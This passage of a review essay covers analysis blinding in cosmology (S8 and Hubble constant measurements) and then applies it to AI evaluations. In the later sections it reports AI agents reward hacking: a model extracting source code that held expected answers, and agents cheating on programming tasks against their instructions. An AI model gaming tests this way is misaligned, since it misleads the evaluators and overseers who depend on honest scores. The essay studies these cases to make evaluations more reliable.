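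This matters because all four reanalyses moved at least one survey's S8 towards the CMB value. The researchers knew which direction would reduce a famous disagreement, and others may have tried changes that lowered S8 or left it unchanged but attracted less attention. The HSC result is the least open to this suspicion, since it rests on new spectra whose value does not depend on cosmology. The rise in KiDS-Legacy is stronger evidence than any of the four reanalyses, because the team obtained it before learning which catalogue was real.

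### How accurate is the review's account of the blinds?

Pantos and Perivolaropoulos argue that readers should give blinding as much attention as shear or redshift calibration when weighing these results, but their descriptions of the surveys' methods need correcting.

In DES, Abbott and colleagues dropped a lens bin after restoring the true data vector, and the Year 3 team removed two redshift bins after seeing all its results. These changes conflict with a description of DES's procedure in which the collaboration blinds its data vector, settles every analysis decision on the altered data and permits no further changes after unblinding.

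The review states that KiDS altered its galaxy shapes to prevent comparisons with earlier catalogues. But the *KiDS-Legacy* team altered them to hide S8, and describes the loss of those comparisons as an unwelcome side effect. For HSC, the review says only that separate teams worked in parallel and compared their results at the end. It omits the main protection, which was the use of three catalogues with different shape calibrations, and also omits the hiding of parameter values.

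These corrections weaken the suggestion that DES had a stronger blind than KiDS. DES analysts worked with the true correlations during the last and most difficult part of the Year 6 analysis. KiDS analysts did not know until the end which of their three catalogues was real, though they could see S8 values for all three. Neither scheme is clearly better, and the difference between them is a poor reason to prefer an S8 of 0.789 or 0.815.

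### Steering, calibration and small scales

The best evidence against steering is that the blinded results did not follow expectations. KiDS had published low S8 values for years, but its final analysis, KiDS-Legacy, produced a high one that surprised the team. The final DES result, from Year 6, remained low after KiDS had moved into agreement with Planck. A strong bias toward earlier lensing results should have made KiDS-Legacy lower, and a strong bias toward the CMB value should have made DES Year 6 higher. Small, unconscious effects remain possible, especially through inherited choices, but confirmation bias is now hard to defend as an explanation of the whole dispute.

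Blinding offers no comparable protection against calibration errors. The KiDS-Legacy team tried calibrating its redshifts with an older set of simulations, and the mean redshifts of its four most distant slices shifted in the same direction by up to 0.016. This raised Σ8 by about 0.015, as much as its error bar. The team rejected the older simulations because they were less realistic and did not extend far enough in distance. Without better ones, it could have run the same blind analysis, passed its tests and published the higher value.

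Modelling small scales poses a similar problem. Gas that black holes blow out of galaxies smooths the distribution of matter and weakens the lensing signal. If a team underestimates this effect, it will infer too low an S8. Bigwood and colleagues (2024), cited in the review, combined DES Year 3 shear with measurements of the gas from its effect on the CMB. They obtained S8 = 0.823, but this value could shift by 0.5σ to 2σ depending on the gas model. Their data favoured a stronger effect than most simulations predict.

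Other analyses suggest a smaller role for gas. A model with almost no smoothing by gas fits the KiDS-Legacy data best, though the data constrain the effect only weakly. Aricò and colleagues (2023) attributed just 0.2σ of the DES Year 3 tension to gas, and more of it to inaccuracies in the predicted clustering of dark matter and to the wide priors of a complicated intrinsic alignment model.

KiDS-Legacy and DES Year 6 now both use a newer program, HMCode2020, to model small-scale clustering. The KiDS team considers it about twice as accurate as HALOFIT, and when the team tested it against two other programs, the differences were much smaller than the current error bars. DES discards most of the small separations to reduce the effect of modelling errors, and found that other assumptions about the gas changed its results by less than 0.3σ. These tests are reassuring, but they cover only the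 known alternatives, and an error shared by all the available models could still bias both surveys.

Methods that do not rely on cosmic shear have not resolved the dispute. Galaxy clusters selected by X-ray emission give S8 = 0.86 ± 0.01, whereas clusters that the South Pole Telescope found through their effect on the CMB give 0.795 ± 0.029. HSC measurements of lensing around galaxies with known redshifts give 0.829 ± 0.011. Each method depends on its own calibration, and the spread between them is larger than the gap between DES and the CMB.

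More data should reduce the part of the disagreement due to chance. The European space telescope Euclid is surveying a much larger area than KiDS or DES, with sharper images than ground-based telescopes can take. Its galaxy shapes will provide a largely separate check on the shear. As random errors shrink, redshift errors and the theory of small scales will matter more, so Euclid will need independent calibrations as well as blinding.

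## What did blinding settle in the Hubble constant dispute?

Blind measurements of the Hubble constant have given values from about 68 to 74 km/s per megaparsec, which covers most of the range in dispute. Blinding makes it unlikely that these teams steered their results, but it has not settled which side is right. The most precise measurements in the nearby universe were not blind. A series of gravitational lens measurements was done with H0 hidden from the analysts, but its error bar was about a quarter of the size the data alone could justify, because every lens model made the same assumption.

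### The two sides

The CMB value of H0 assumes ΛCDM. Combined data from Planck and the two ground-based telescopes give 67.24 ± 0.35. Galaxy surveys reach a similar value through BAO, the standard ruler that DESI measures. BAO data alone fix only the product of H0 and the ruler's length r_d. Cosmologists calculate r_d from the density of ordinary matter (baryons), which they infer from the light elements formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. With this input, DESI's second data release gives 68.51 ± 0.58. DESI's blind covers the distances but not the baryon density. Abbott and colleagues find 68.3 in a joint fit for DES Year 6, but the fit includes the CMB, so this is not independent evidence.

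Most measurements in the nearby universe give about 73. The best known come from SH0ES, a team that used Cepheids and Type Ia supernovae to obtain 73.04 ± 1.04 in 2022. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined many such methods and found 73.50 ± 0.81. This is 7.1σ above the CMB value and 5.0σ above DESI's.

The 2025 group worked unblinded, but before calculating anything it voted on which methods to include in its main result and agreed to publish whatever value came out. This kept members from dropping a method after seeing its effect on the total, but they already knew what H0 each method had given in earlier papers. The group's tests are more persuasive, because removing the Cepheids hardly changes the result, and replacing the supernovae with other distance indicators changes it by less than 0.1, although the error bar doubles.

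### What a distance ladder can hide

SH0ES measures distances in three steps, which astronomers call a distance ladder. It first uses geometry to find the distances to a few nearby "anchors", such as the galaxy NGC 4258, where clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole. It then compares Cepheids in the anchors with Cepheids in galaxies that have hosted a supernova. A Cepheid's pulsation period indicates its true brightness, so the comparison gives the distances to those galaxies. Finally, it uses their supernovae to calibrate more distant ones, whose motion is almost entirely due to the expansion of the universe.

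Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, with larger numbers for fainter objects. If m is the magnitude a star appears to have and M is its true brightness on the same scale, its distance D in megaparsecs follows from

m − M = 5 log₁₀ D + 25.

An error of 0.1 magnitudes shifts H0 by almost 5 per cent. The gap between the SH0ES and CMB values of H0 corresponds to about 0.18 magnitudes.

A team can therefore hide H0 by adding a secret number to the magnitudes. Suppose the unaltered data would give an H0 of 70, and a program makes the stars in all the supernova galaxies 0.12 magnitudes fainter but leaves the anchor unchanged. The galaxies seem 5.7 per cent farther away, and the analysts find 66.2, slightly below the CMB value. With the opposite offset, they would find 74.0. If the program uses the same offset for every filter, the stars keep their colours, so the analysts can still select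 stars and look for faults. A team can also hide only the final H0, as the 2006 supernova team did with Ωm and ΩΛ.

### A blind repeat of the SH0ES analysis

Zhang, Childress and colleagues (2017), in *A blinded determination of H0 from low-redshift Type Ia supernovae*, used both kinds of offset. The distant supernovae determine only a combination of H0 and the supernovae's true brightness, so anyone who knew the brightness could work out H0. A program drew the two offsets at random and never printed them. The team kept the blind through the first round of refereeing, so the referee had to judge the method without knowing the result.

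Zhang and colleagues used the data from the 2011 SH0ES analysis, which included Cepheids in NGC 4258 and in eight supernova host galaxies. They describe their result as the first blinded measurement of H0 from supernovae, which implies that the 2011 and 2016 SH0ES analyses were not blind.

Zhang and colleagues ran 108 fits, combining 18 versions of the Cepheid analysis with six selections of supernovae. The choice of anchor mattered most. Converted to H0, the averages range from about 67 with only the Large Magellanic Cloud as an anchor to about 79 with only the Milky Way. With those two and NGC 4258 together, the averages range from 71.7 to 73.1. An analyst who chose a single anchor after seeing the results could have supported either side of the dispute. Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the fits that used all three anchors.

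Zhang and colleagues found 72.5 ± 3.1 (statistical) ± 0.77 (systematic), whereas SH0ES had found 73.8 ± 2.4. The difference comes from a newer distance to NGC 4258. With the old distance, the blind analysis also gives 73.8, which confirms the SH0ES value and is good evidence that SH0ES had not steered the later steps of its 2011 analysis. But the total error grew from 3.3 to 4.4 per cent, mainly because Zhang and colleagues allowed for errors that many supernovae share. Their result was only 1.5σ above Planck's, which weakened the case for a tension.

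Zhang and colleagues remeasured the supernovae from published brightness data but took the Cepheid measurements from SH0ES, so their repeat could not test those measurements. If SH0ES had misjudged the brightness of Cepheids in crowded parts of its images, the blind result would have contained the same error.

### Three kinds of star

The Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP) set out to measure the stars themselves again with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), using Cepheids and two other kinds of star. Red giants all reach nearly the same maximum brightness before helium ignites in their cores, so astronomers can estimate a galaxy's distance from how bright its brightest red giants appear. JAGB stars, which are certain carbon-rich giants, all have nearly the same intrinsic brightness in the infrared. The program observed ten galaxies that had hosted 11 supernovae, with NGC 4258 as the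 anchor.

According to *Coordinated JWST Imaging of Three Distance Indicators in a SN Host Galaxy* (2024), the blind covered both the relative distances of the galaxies and the overall scale. Freedman, Madore and colleagues (2024) report in *Status Report on the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP)* that a program added a random number to the magnitudes in each galaxy, including NGC 4258, and that the six authors worked with the altered data for a year and a half. A week before unblinding, one of them received the true data to check for gross errors. The other five saw the results for the first time at a meeting on 13 March 2024.

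Only the JAGB analysis was left unchanged after unblinding. Tests then revealed a problem in the processing of the Hubble Space Telescope data for the Cepheids, and the team is now reanalysing those data. For the red giants, the team revised its error estimates and, in four of 13 fields, the area from which it selected stars. These four fields had the largest uncertainties because they contained too few stars near the maximum brightness. The new selection raised H0 by less than one error bar, away from the CMB value and towards the SH0ES one. Although the team chose it after seeing the result, the direction of the change makes it hard to suspect the team of defending its earlier value of 69.8.

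The JAGB stars give an H0 of 67.80 ± 2.17 (statistical) ± 1.64 (systematic), and the red giants observed with JWST give 68.81 ± 1.79 ± 1.32. The team left three galaxies out of the JAGB analysis because the measured brightness of their stars did not settle to a stable value away from the centre. Including them would have raised the JAGB value to 68.75. Because the team excluded them while still blind, readers have no reason to suspect that it did so to lower H0.

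The program's preferred value is 70.39, with a total error of about 1.9. It also uses older Hubble observations of red giants, which increase the number of calibrating supernovae to 24. This makes it more precise than the JWST values but less blind, since the team had already published many of the older distances and the H0 they implied. It is about 1.5σ above Planck's 67.4 ± 0.5 and about 1.5σ below the 73.50 of Casertano and colleagues, so it does not rule out either.

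### The argument over the sample

SH0ES replied to an early version of these results that used only the JWST distances. In *JWST Validates HST Distance Measurements*, Riess, Scolnic and colleagues (2024) did not dispute those distances, but attributed the program's low H0 to its small sample of supernovae. They compared Hubble's Cepheid distances with eight other sets of measurements, from both teams and both telescopes, and found typical differences of 0.03 magnitudes, a sixth of the Hubble tension.

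Even after corrections, individual supernovae differ in true brightness by 0.12 to 0.19 magnitudes. If the scatter is 0.15, the average of 11 supernovae is uncertain by about 0.045 magnitudes, or 1.5 in H0, compared with about 0.8 in H0 for the 42 supernovae in the full SH0ES sample. Riess and colleagues calculated that the choice of supernovae could explain the whole difference of about 2.5 between the JWST result and their own. When they combined the JWST data of both teams, which cover 16 supernovae, they found an H0 of 72.6 ± 2.0, compared with 72.8 from the Hubble Cepheids in the same galaxies.

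In their reply, Riess and colleagues also identify a gap in the blinding. SH0ES had already published the true brightness of most of these supernovae, so anyone could have estimated from the list of target galaxies whether the sample would give a high or a low H0. A secret offset in the stars' magnitudes does not hide this. Riess and colleagues say only that this could have caused bias, and the program had practical reasons for its choice, since it needed nearby galaxies in which it could observe all three kinds of star. The same caution applies to the reply, because Riess and colleagues also knew what the Hubble data implied for each galaxy they added.

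Freedman and colleagues answer that the criticism no longer applies to a sample of 24. Enlarging the sample raised their red-giant value from 68.81 to 70.39, in the direction SH0ES had predicted, but it still differs from the SH0ES value by about 2.7. The two teams' distances to the galaxies they have in common now differ by only 1.2 per cent on average, which accounts for less than 1 of the 2.7. The rest depends on which supernovae calibrate the ladder, how much weight each receives and whose brightness measurements a team uses. In one comparison, switching to the supernova compilation that SH0ES uses raised the program's H0 by 1.7. The dispute is therefore now largely about the supernovae, which the program did not blind when it blinded its analysis of the stars.

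### Time delays in gravitational lenses

Gravitational lenses offer a way to measure H0 without a distance ladder. If a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar, its gravity can bend the quasar's light into two or four separate images. The light of each image takes a different path, so when the quasar brightens, one image brightens before another. Astronomers use the shapes and positions of the images to model the galaxy's mass, and the delay between two images is then

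Δt = (D / c) Δτ,

where Δτ comes from the mass model, c is the speed of light and D combines the distances to the galaxy and the quasar. D is inversely proportional to H0. If the measured delay is 10 per cent shorter than the model predicts for H0 = 70, all the distances are 10 per cent shorter and H0 is about 78.

The H0LiCOW collaboration hid H0 while it built its models. Zhang and colleagues quote its early result of 71.9 (+2.4, −3.0). TDCOSMO, which formed in 2020 and continued this work, has a similar rule. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's software hides the central value of each parameter, as HSC's does. The team reveals the values after internal review and publishes them without changes.

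By 2020, measurements from seven lenses gave a Hubble constant of 74.2 ± 1.6, an error of 2 per cent. This was 4σ above the Planck value, and because the method used no Cepheids or supernovae, it looked like strong independent support for SH0ES.

### The assumption behind the small error

These analyses assumed that the density of a lens galaxy follows a simple formula, falling to zero far from the centre. The images cannot test this. If κ is the galaxy's mass density at each point on the sky, in suitable units, an analyst can replace it with

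κ′ = λκ + (1 − λ),

which multiplies the original density by λ and adds a uniform sheet of mass. The new model produces images in the same positions and with the same relative brightness, but it multiplies the predicted delays by λ. To match the measured delay, H0 must change by the same factor. With λ = 0.91, for example, 74.2 becomes 67.5, and the Hubble tension disappears.

In 2020, TDCOSMO made λ a free parameter, constrained only by the speeds of stars inside the lens galaxies, which depend on how the mass is distributed. For the same seven lenses, H0 rose only from 74.2 to 74.5, but its error grew from 2 to 8 per cent. The disagreement with Planck fell from 4σ to a little over 1σ, although nobody had found a mistake in the data.

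TDCOSMO then added 33 lens galaxies without measured delays to learn more about λ and recover some precision. H0 fell to 67.4 (+4.1, −3.2), exactly Planck's value. The shift was not statistically significant, and the team later learned that the errors on the stellar speeds in these galaxies had been underestimated. Its 2025 analysis used better spectra and eight lenses with delays, and its blind result was 71.6 (+3.9, −3.3). This time, adding galaxies without delays raised H0 to 74.3.

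The latest analysis has 11 lenses, and JWST has mapped the motions of stars in six of them. The team unblinded it on 23 September 2026 and found a Hubble constant of 71.1 (+2.4, −2.3) km/s/Mpc, or 71.3 with the extra galaxies. The fit uses the recalibrated DES supernovae to constrain Ωm but not the distance scale. The result is 1.6σ above Planck and 0.9σ below Casertano and colleagues.

A companion letter, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026), states that the lens measurement alone is not precise enough to settle the dispute. Combining it with H0 values from orbiting water vapour in distant galaxies and from the ages of star clusters gives a 2.7σ tension with Planck, without any distance ladder. The lens measurement was blind, but the team chose the other values from published results. Observations now under way should reduce the error of the lens method to 1.5 per cent,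 or about 1.1 in H0, enough to separate 67 from 73.

The blinds in this field worked as intended. H0 rose by only 0.3 when TDCOSMO dropped the assumption, which gives no sign that anyone had steered the earlier result. But agreement between the seven lenses could not test an assumption that all seven models shared. The simple formula may even be nearly right, since 71.1 is only 4 per cent below 74.2 and the new error is 3 per cent, but the old analyses did not justify such confidence in it. TDCOSMO exposed the problem by examining what the images could determine, and hiding H0 had no effect on that.

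The early-universe values, from the CMB and DESI, also share an assumption, because both depend on calculating r_d with standard physics. If some unknown effect had made r_d about 7 per cent shorter, DESI's 68.5 would become 73.5, and blinding the analysis by altering the galaxies' redshifts could not have revealed it. Theorists have proposed such effects, including a form of dark energy in the early universe, but have not agreed on one.

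### Is the missing blind a serious objection to SH0ES?

The table compares the late-universe results by how much their analysts could see. The error bars combine statistical and systematic errors.

| Measurement | H0 | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| SH0ES, 2022 | 73.0 ± 1.0 | Not blind |
| Casertano and colleagues | 73.5 ± 0.8 | Not blind, but methods chosen before the calculation |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2011 SH0ES data | 72.5 ± 3.2 | Blind |
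| CCHP, JAGB stars | 67.8 ± 2.7 | Blind, no later changes |
| CCHP, red giants with JWST | 68.8 ± 2.2 | Blind, with later changes in four fields |
| CCHP, red giants with both telescopes | 70.4 ± 1.9 | Partly blind |
| TDCOSMO, 2026 | 71.1 (+2.4, −2.3) | Blind |

The blind values are all lower than the unblinded ones, but this is only weak evidence that SH0ES steered its result upwards. None of the blind values is more than about 2σ below 73.5, and the two lowest are not independent, because they share an anchor and most of their supernovae. Zhang and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of a blind and an unblinded analysis of the same data, and the two analyses agreed once they used the same distance to NGC 4258.

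The history of the SH0ES value is a better reason for concern. Freedman and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2022 analyses for the galaxies that appear in both. On average, SH0ES had increased its distances by 0.035 magnitudes, which on its own would lower H0 by 1.6 per cent. It had also made the supernovae 0.03 magnitudes fainter, which would raise H0 by 1.4 per cent. The two revisions nearly cancelled, and the published value went from 73.24 to 73.04. Each revision may be correct, and the 2022 analysis also included many more supernovae, so the stability could be a coincidence. But the team may also have stopped looking for errors once its old value had returned, a possibility that a secret offset would have ruled out.

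Critics of SH0ES can also see the result while they do their analysis. Freedman and colleagues estimate that the tension between SH0ES and Planck is about 3σ instead of 5σ. They start from an older SH0ES value, 74.03, and subtract the effect of revised distances, but they treat the revision of the supernovae only as extra uncertainty. If they had also corrected for the supernova revision, H0 would return to about 73 and the tension would be 3.7σ, even with their larger error bar.

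Many people have checked SH0ES's work, which is a strong defence of it. SH0ES has published results for each anchor separately, and in 2022 these ranged from 72.5 to 73.6, much closer together than in the 2011 data. Outside groups tried other ways of rejecting or down-weighting unusual Cepheids and found 72.5 for the 2011 data and 73.75 for the 2016 data. Another group combined the SH0ES Cepheid distances with a different set of distant supernovae and found 73.4. Readers can see from these variants how much each choice can change the answer, which blinding does not show. The variants are limited, however, because they all start from Cepheid measurements that SH0ES made.

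The CCHP distances do not have this limitation. CCHP, a rival team, measured many of the same galaxies blind, using different stars and a different telescope, and its distances came within about 1 per cent of those from SH0ES. Most of these galaxies are relatively close, and Freedman and colleagues warn that crowding could still affect Cepheids beyond about 40 Mpc. For the nearer galaxies, it seems unlikely that SH0ES could have shifted its distances by more than a small fraction of the 8 per cent it would need.

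The lack of blinding is therefore a serious reason to suspect that the SH0ES error bar is too small, but a poor explanation of the whole tension. The remaining difference in distances changes H0 by about 1 km/s/Mpc, and the revision of the supernovae changes it by about another 1. If both were errors that raised the SH0ES value, correcting them would lower it to about 71, still well above Planck's. Blinding would now be most useful for the supernova magnitudes, because they are still being revised by as much as the quoted error, and both teams know which direction would favour their own result.

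## What would an AI evaluation have to hide and freeze?

In an AI evaluation, a team gives a model a set of tasks and scores what it does. The result can affect whether a developer releases the model and how it compares with a rival's, so the team often knows which score would be welcome. The team also makes many choices that affect the score, some after seeing results. To borrow the surveys' methods, it would have to hide the score from itself while making these choices, and freeze them before looking.

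### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, sets out the usual vocabulary. Each problem is a task, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the model's reasoning and actions. The trial is scored by a grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person. The scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The table matches these parts to those of a galaxy survey.

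| Galaxy survey | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Images and galaxy catalogue | Transcripts |
| Data vector | Scores on each task |
| Cosmological parameter, such as S8 | Capability, or rate of misbehaviour |
| Nuisance parameter | Difficulty of a task, error rate of the grader |
| Data cuts | Selection of tasks, rules for excluding tasks or trials |
| Null test | An agent that does nothing should score zero |
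| Expected value, such as Planck's S8 | Danger threshold, or a rival's score |

The frozen pipeline would also include the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the grader and the statistics. The null test in the table can fail in practice. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that TauBench, a well-known test, counted empty responses as successes. That report comes from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on common tests.

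The simplest measure of capability is the share of tasks a model passes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, instead fits a parameter to the scores, much as a cosmologist does. METR (2026) models the chance that an AI passes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

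Some safety policies use evaluation results. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks as a key component of the "medium" risk level for autonomous models. A developer may therefore want a high score for advertising and a low one for safety assessment.

### 138 passes out of 300

Suppose a model passes 138 of 300 tasks, or 46 per cent, but the team expected 50 per cent, which is also a danger threshold. The team finds the score suspiciously low, so it reads the transcripts of the 162 failures. In 24 of them it finds a real fault in the task, such as a test that rejects a correct answer. It drops those tasks, and the score becomes 138 of 276, or 50 per cent. In general, a team with s passes among n tasks reaches a threshold T by dropping n − s/T failed tasks.

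Now suppose the team drops 24 tasks by a rule it applies without seeing any outcomes. If the rule is unrelated to whether the model passes, it removes about 11 passes and 13 failures. That leaves 127 passes out of 276 tasks, which is still 46 per cent, give or take a point.

Real faults often affect the outcome. If all 24 tasks were impossible, even a blind review would remove 24 failures, and 50 per cent would be the better estimate. The bias comes from searching only the failures, because some of the 138 passes may be on tasks whose tests accept wrong answers. If there are 24 tasks of each kind, removing both kinds leaves 114 passes out of 252 tasks, or 45 per cent.

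A team that wants to stay below the threshold has the opposite incentive. Suppose its model passes 162 of 300 tasks, or 54 per cent, and the team checks the passes for lucky guesses, leaked answers and cheating. Every correction it makes may be valid, but if it drops 25 of the passed tasks, the score falls to 137 of 275, just under 50 per cent. If it counts them as failures instead, 13 are enough, because that leaves 149 of 300.

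The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. If the model had a 46 per cent chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would pass 84 per cent of tasks if one success in three attempts were enough, but only 10 per cent if all three had to succeed. The team also has to decide what counts as crossing the threshold. With 300 tasks, the 95 per cent interval around 46 per cent runs from about 40 to 52 per cent. The model is below the threshold if the policy uses the best estimate, but not if the whole interval must lie below 50 per cent.

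### How far such choices move real results

Excluding tasks for technical reasons usually has a small effect. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, as it explains in *SWE-bench Verified*. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it would have changed the one score Epoch checked by 0.1. When OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, it left out 23 tasks for the same reason and published both the score without them, 54.6 per cent, and the score if they count as failures, 52.1 per cent.

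Searching for broken tasks can have a larger effect. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 tasks. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Removing the flawed tasks would raise a model with that score to about 97 per cent if it had failed all 82, but only to about 89 per cent if it had passed 31 of them. The second case is a realistic possibility, because GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had seen solutions during training.

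OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark rather than rescore its models without the flawed tasks, and so avoided the bias. But its audit left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, where tests that accept wrong answers would be most likely to go unnoticed. Judgements of what counts as a broken task also differ. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were invalid, and thought a looser criterion would bring the share closer to 5. The 24 tasks in the example above are 8 per cent of the total, which is within that range.

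OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for faults in both directions in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter that used the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken. For 9.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, the main fault they reported was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers were partially blinded, because they formed an opinion from the task, its tests and a reference solution before they saw any transcripts, but the filter had already used the models' attempts to choose which tasks they reviewed.

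The choice of scaffold and grader can matter more than the choice of tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The HAL team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with the team's standard scaffold and 78 per cent with Anthropic's own. The earlier Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold. The score for Opus 4.5 rose to 95 per cent after the team accepted its answers on eight tasks that the grader had marked wrong and removed a ninth task that nobody could complete any more.

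One of these answers was 96.12 where the expected answer was 96.124991, so the corrections look justified. But a researcher at Anthropic, the model's developer, found the errors, and all of them had lowered the model's score. The HAL team checked the corrections but describes no similar check of the answers that the grader had accepted. It also notes that some grading errors appear only when a strong agent solves a task in an unexpected way. Freezing the grader too early would preserve such errors, so a team needs a way to keep reading transcripts without learning the score.

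The largest shift comes from how METR treated cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment, for example to extract source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model did not reach the "critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, based partly on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR openly stated that it relied on this trend, so readers can judge that expectation as they would a prior. If METR had instead used the trend to choose among the three figures, the published horizon would have agreed with the trend because of that choice.

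Statistical choices have smaller but not negligible effects. In its March analysis, METR reports that correcting a mistake in its fitting method lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other reasonable curves lower them by up to 35 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, using only unpublished tasks reduces the horizon from about 12 hours to 7. Oddly, when METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then drop more steeply. Most of the alternatives stay within METR's error bars, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

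METR (2026) had already revised its set of tasks in January, removing 15, changing 53 and adding 73, for a total of 228. With the revised set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Among models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the change in trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, which it says arose because it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. It removed or changed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, so the revision was not designed to move horizons in one direction.

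Measurements of misbehaviour can be just as sensitive to the prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when the prompt included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The second group also believed it was part of a team, so the sentence was not the only difference, but in another experiment, agents working alone without the sentence cheated in only 7 per cent of cases. An evaluator could therefore report a cheating rate of about 6 per cent or 44 per cent for the same model.

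A developer can also run the same test several times and publish the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test many models privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

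If the error ranges on these scores are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much the company gained. Several of them work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, but the result for identical entries does not depend on their view of the rules. That result also shows that hiding names from the voters gives no protection if the developers can see the scores and choose among them.

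These cases show that defensible choices can shift a result by much more than its statistical error. None of them proves that anyone steered a result, and several are public because the teams themselves reported them.

### What evaluators already hide

Evaluators most often hide the test from the model. Machine-learning researchers traditionally set aside their test data without using it until they have finished training and choosing their models, according to *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which studies whether automated research systems follow this rule. The HAL team held back a second set of papers and planned to open it once an agent passed 80 per cent on CORE-Bench. Hiding the test keeps developers from training on the answers, but evaluators can still adjust the grading after they see the scores.

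*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the surveys' practice, with an AI agent in place of the physicist. The agent develops an analysis on one simulated particle-physics data set. The benchmark then freezes the analysis and runs it on many sealed data sets with different true values. An agent that simply recalls the known mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, will be wrong on every data set with a different mass.

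Other teams hide identities from the graders. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) sets out to measure how AI graders' scores change when the graders are told which model wrote an answer. It also proposes a commit-reveal protocol, in which graders publish an encrypted fingerprint of their scores first and the scores themselves later, so nobody can change them unnoticed in between. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, blinding AI analysts wherever one would blind a person doing the same work. It adds that removing a name is not always enough, because other details may reveal the identity.

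A few studies also control when the researchers see the results. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports three blind comparisons of AI generators with a base model, covering 1,885 pairs. The researchers registered each comparison in advance, including the decision to leave out ties, and did not look at the results until all the votes were in. Counting a tie as half a win would have lowered the main win rate from 65 to 60.5 per cent. Without the registration, a reader might wonder why they chose the more favourable rule.

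Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents. Before each one, a written protocol fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Vaid dated any later amendments and gave the reasons. A program flagged possible cheating. AI readers who did not know which condition an agent had been in then checked every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others, which can reveal cheating that the program missed. In the first experiment, the readers confirmed only 78 per cent of the flags. After the program was revised, they confirmed at least 99 per cent in the next six.

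The protocols are in the project's own repository, and Vaid plans to release them with the published article, so outsiders cannot yet check the dates. Preregistration fixes a plan before the data exist, whereas blinding lets a team keep improving its analysis after it has the data. Vaid knew the results of earlier experiments when planning later ones, which is legitimate because each new experiment produced new data.

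*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) shows how easily routine software can break an embargo. The researchers deposited their protocol with an outside archive and planned to evaluate 60 trained systems only after all of them had finished. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so people saw results early. The researchers then corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 before the final verdict. They disclose all this and say they did not change the scientific protocol in response to the results, but readers have to take that partly on trust.

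In most of these studies, the people who choose the exclusions and statistics can still see the score. The three blinds below would hide it from them, each at a different stage of the work. They are illustrations adapted from the survey methods, not published protocols.

### Shuffled labels for reading transcripts

Loureiro and colleagues note that cosmologists have only one universe to observe, but an AI evaluator can run other models on the same tasks. For this blind, a key-holder outside the team runs the new model, an older model with a published score and a weakened copy of the new one. The weakened copy has fewer tools or a smaller computing budget, and the key-holder keeps the details secret. The key-holder removes the models' names and labels the three transcripts for each task A, B and C, in a new random order each time.

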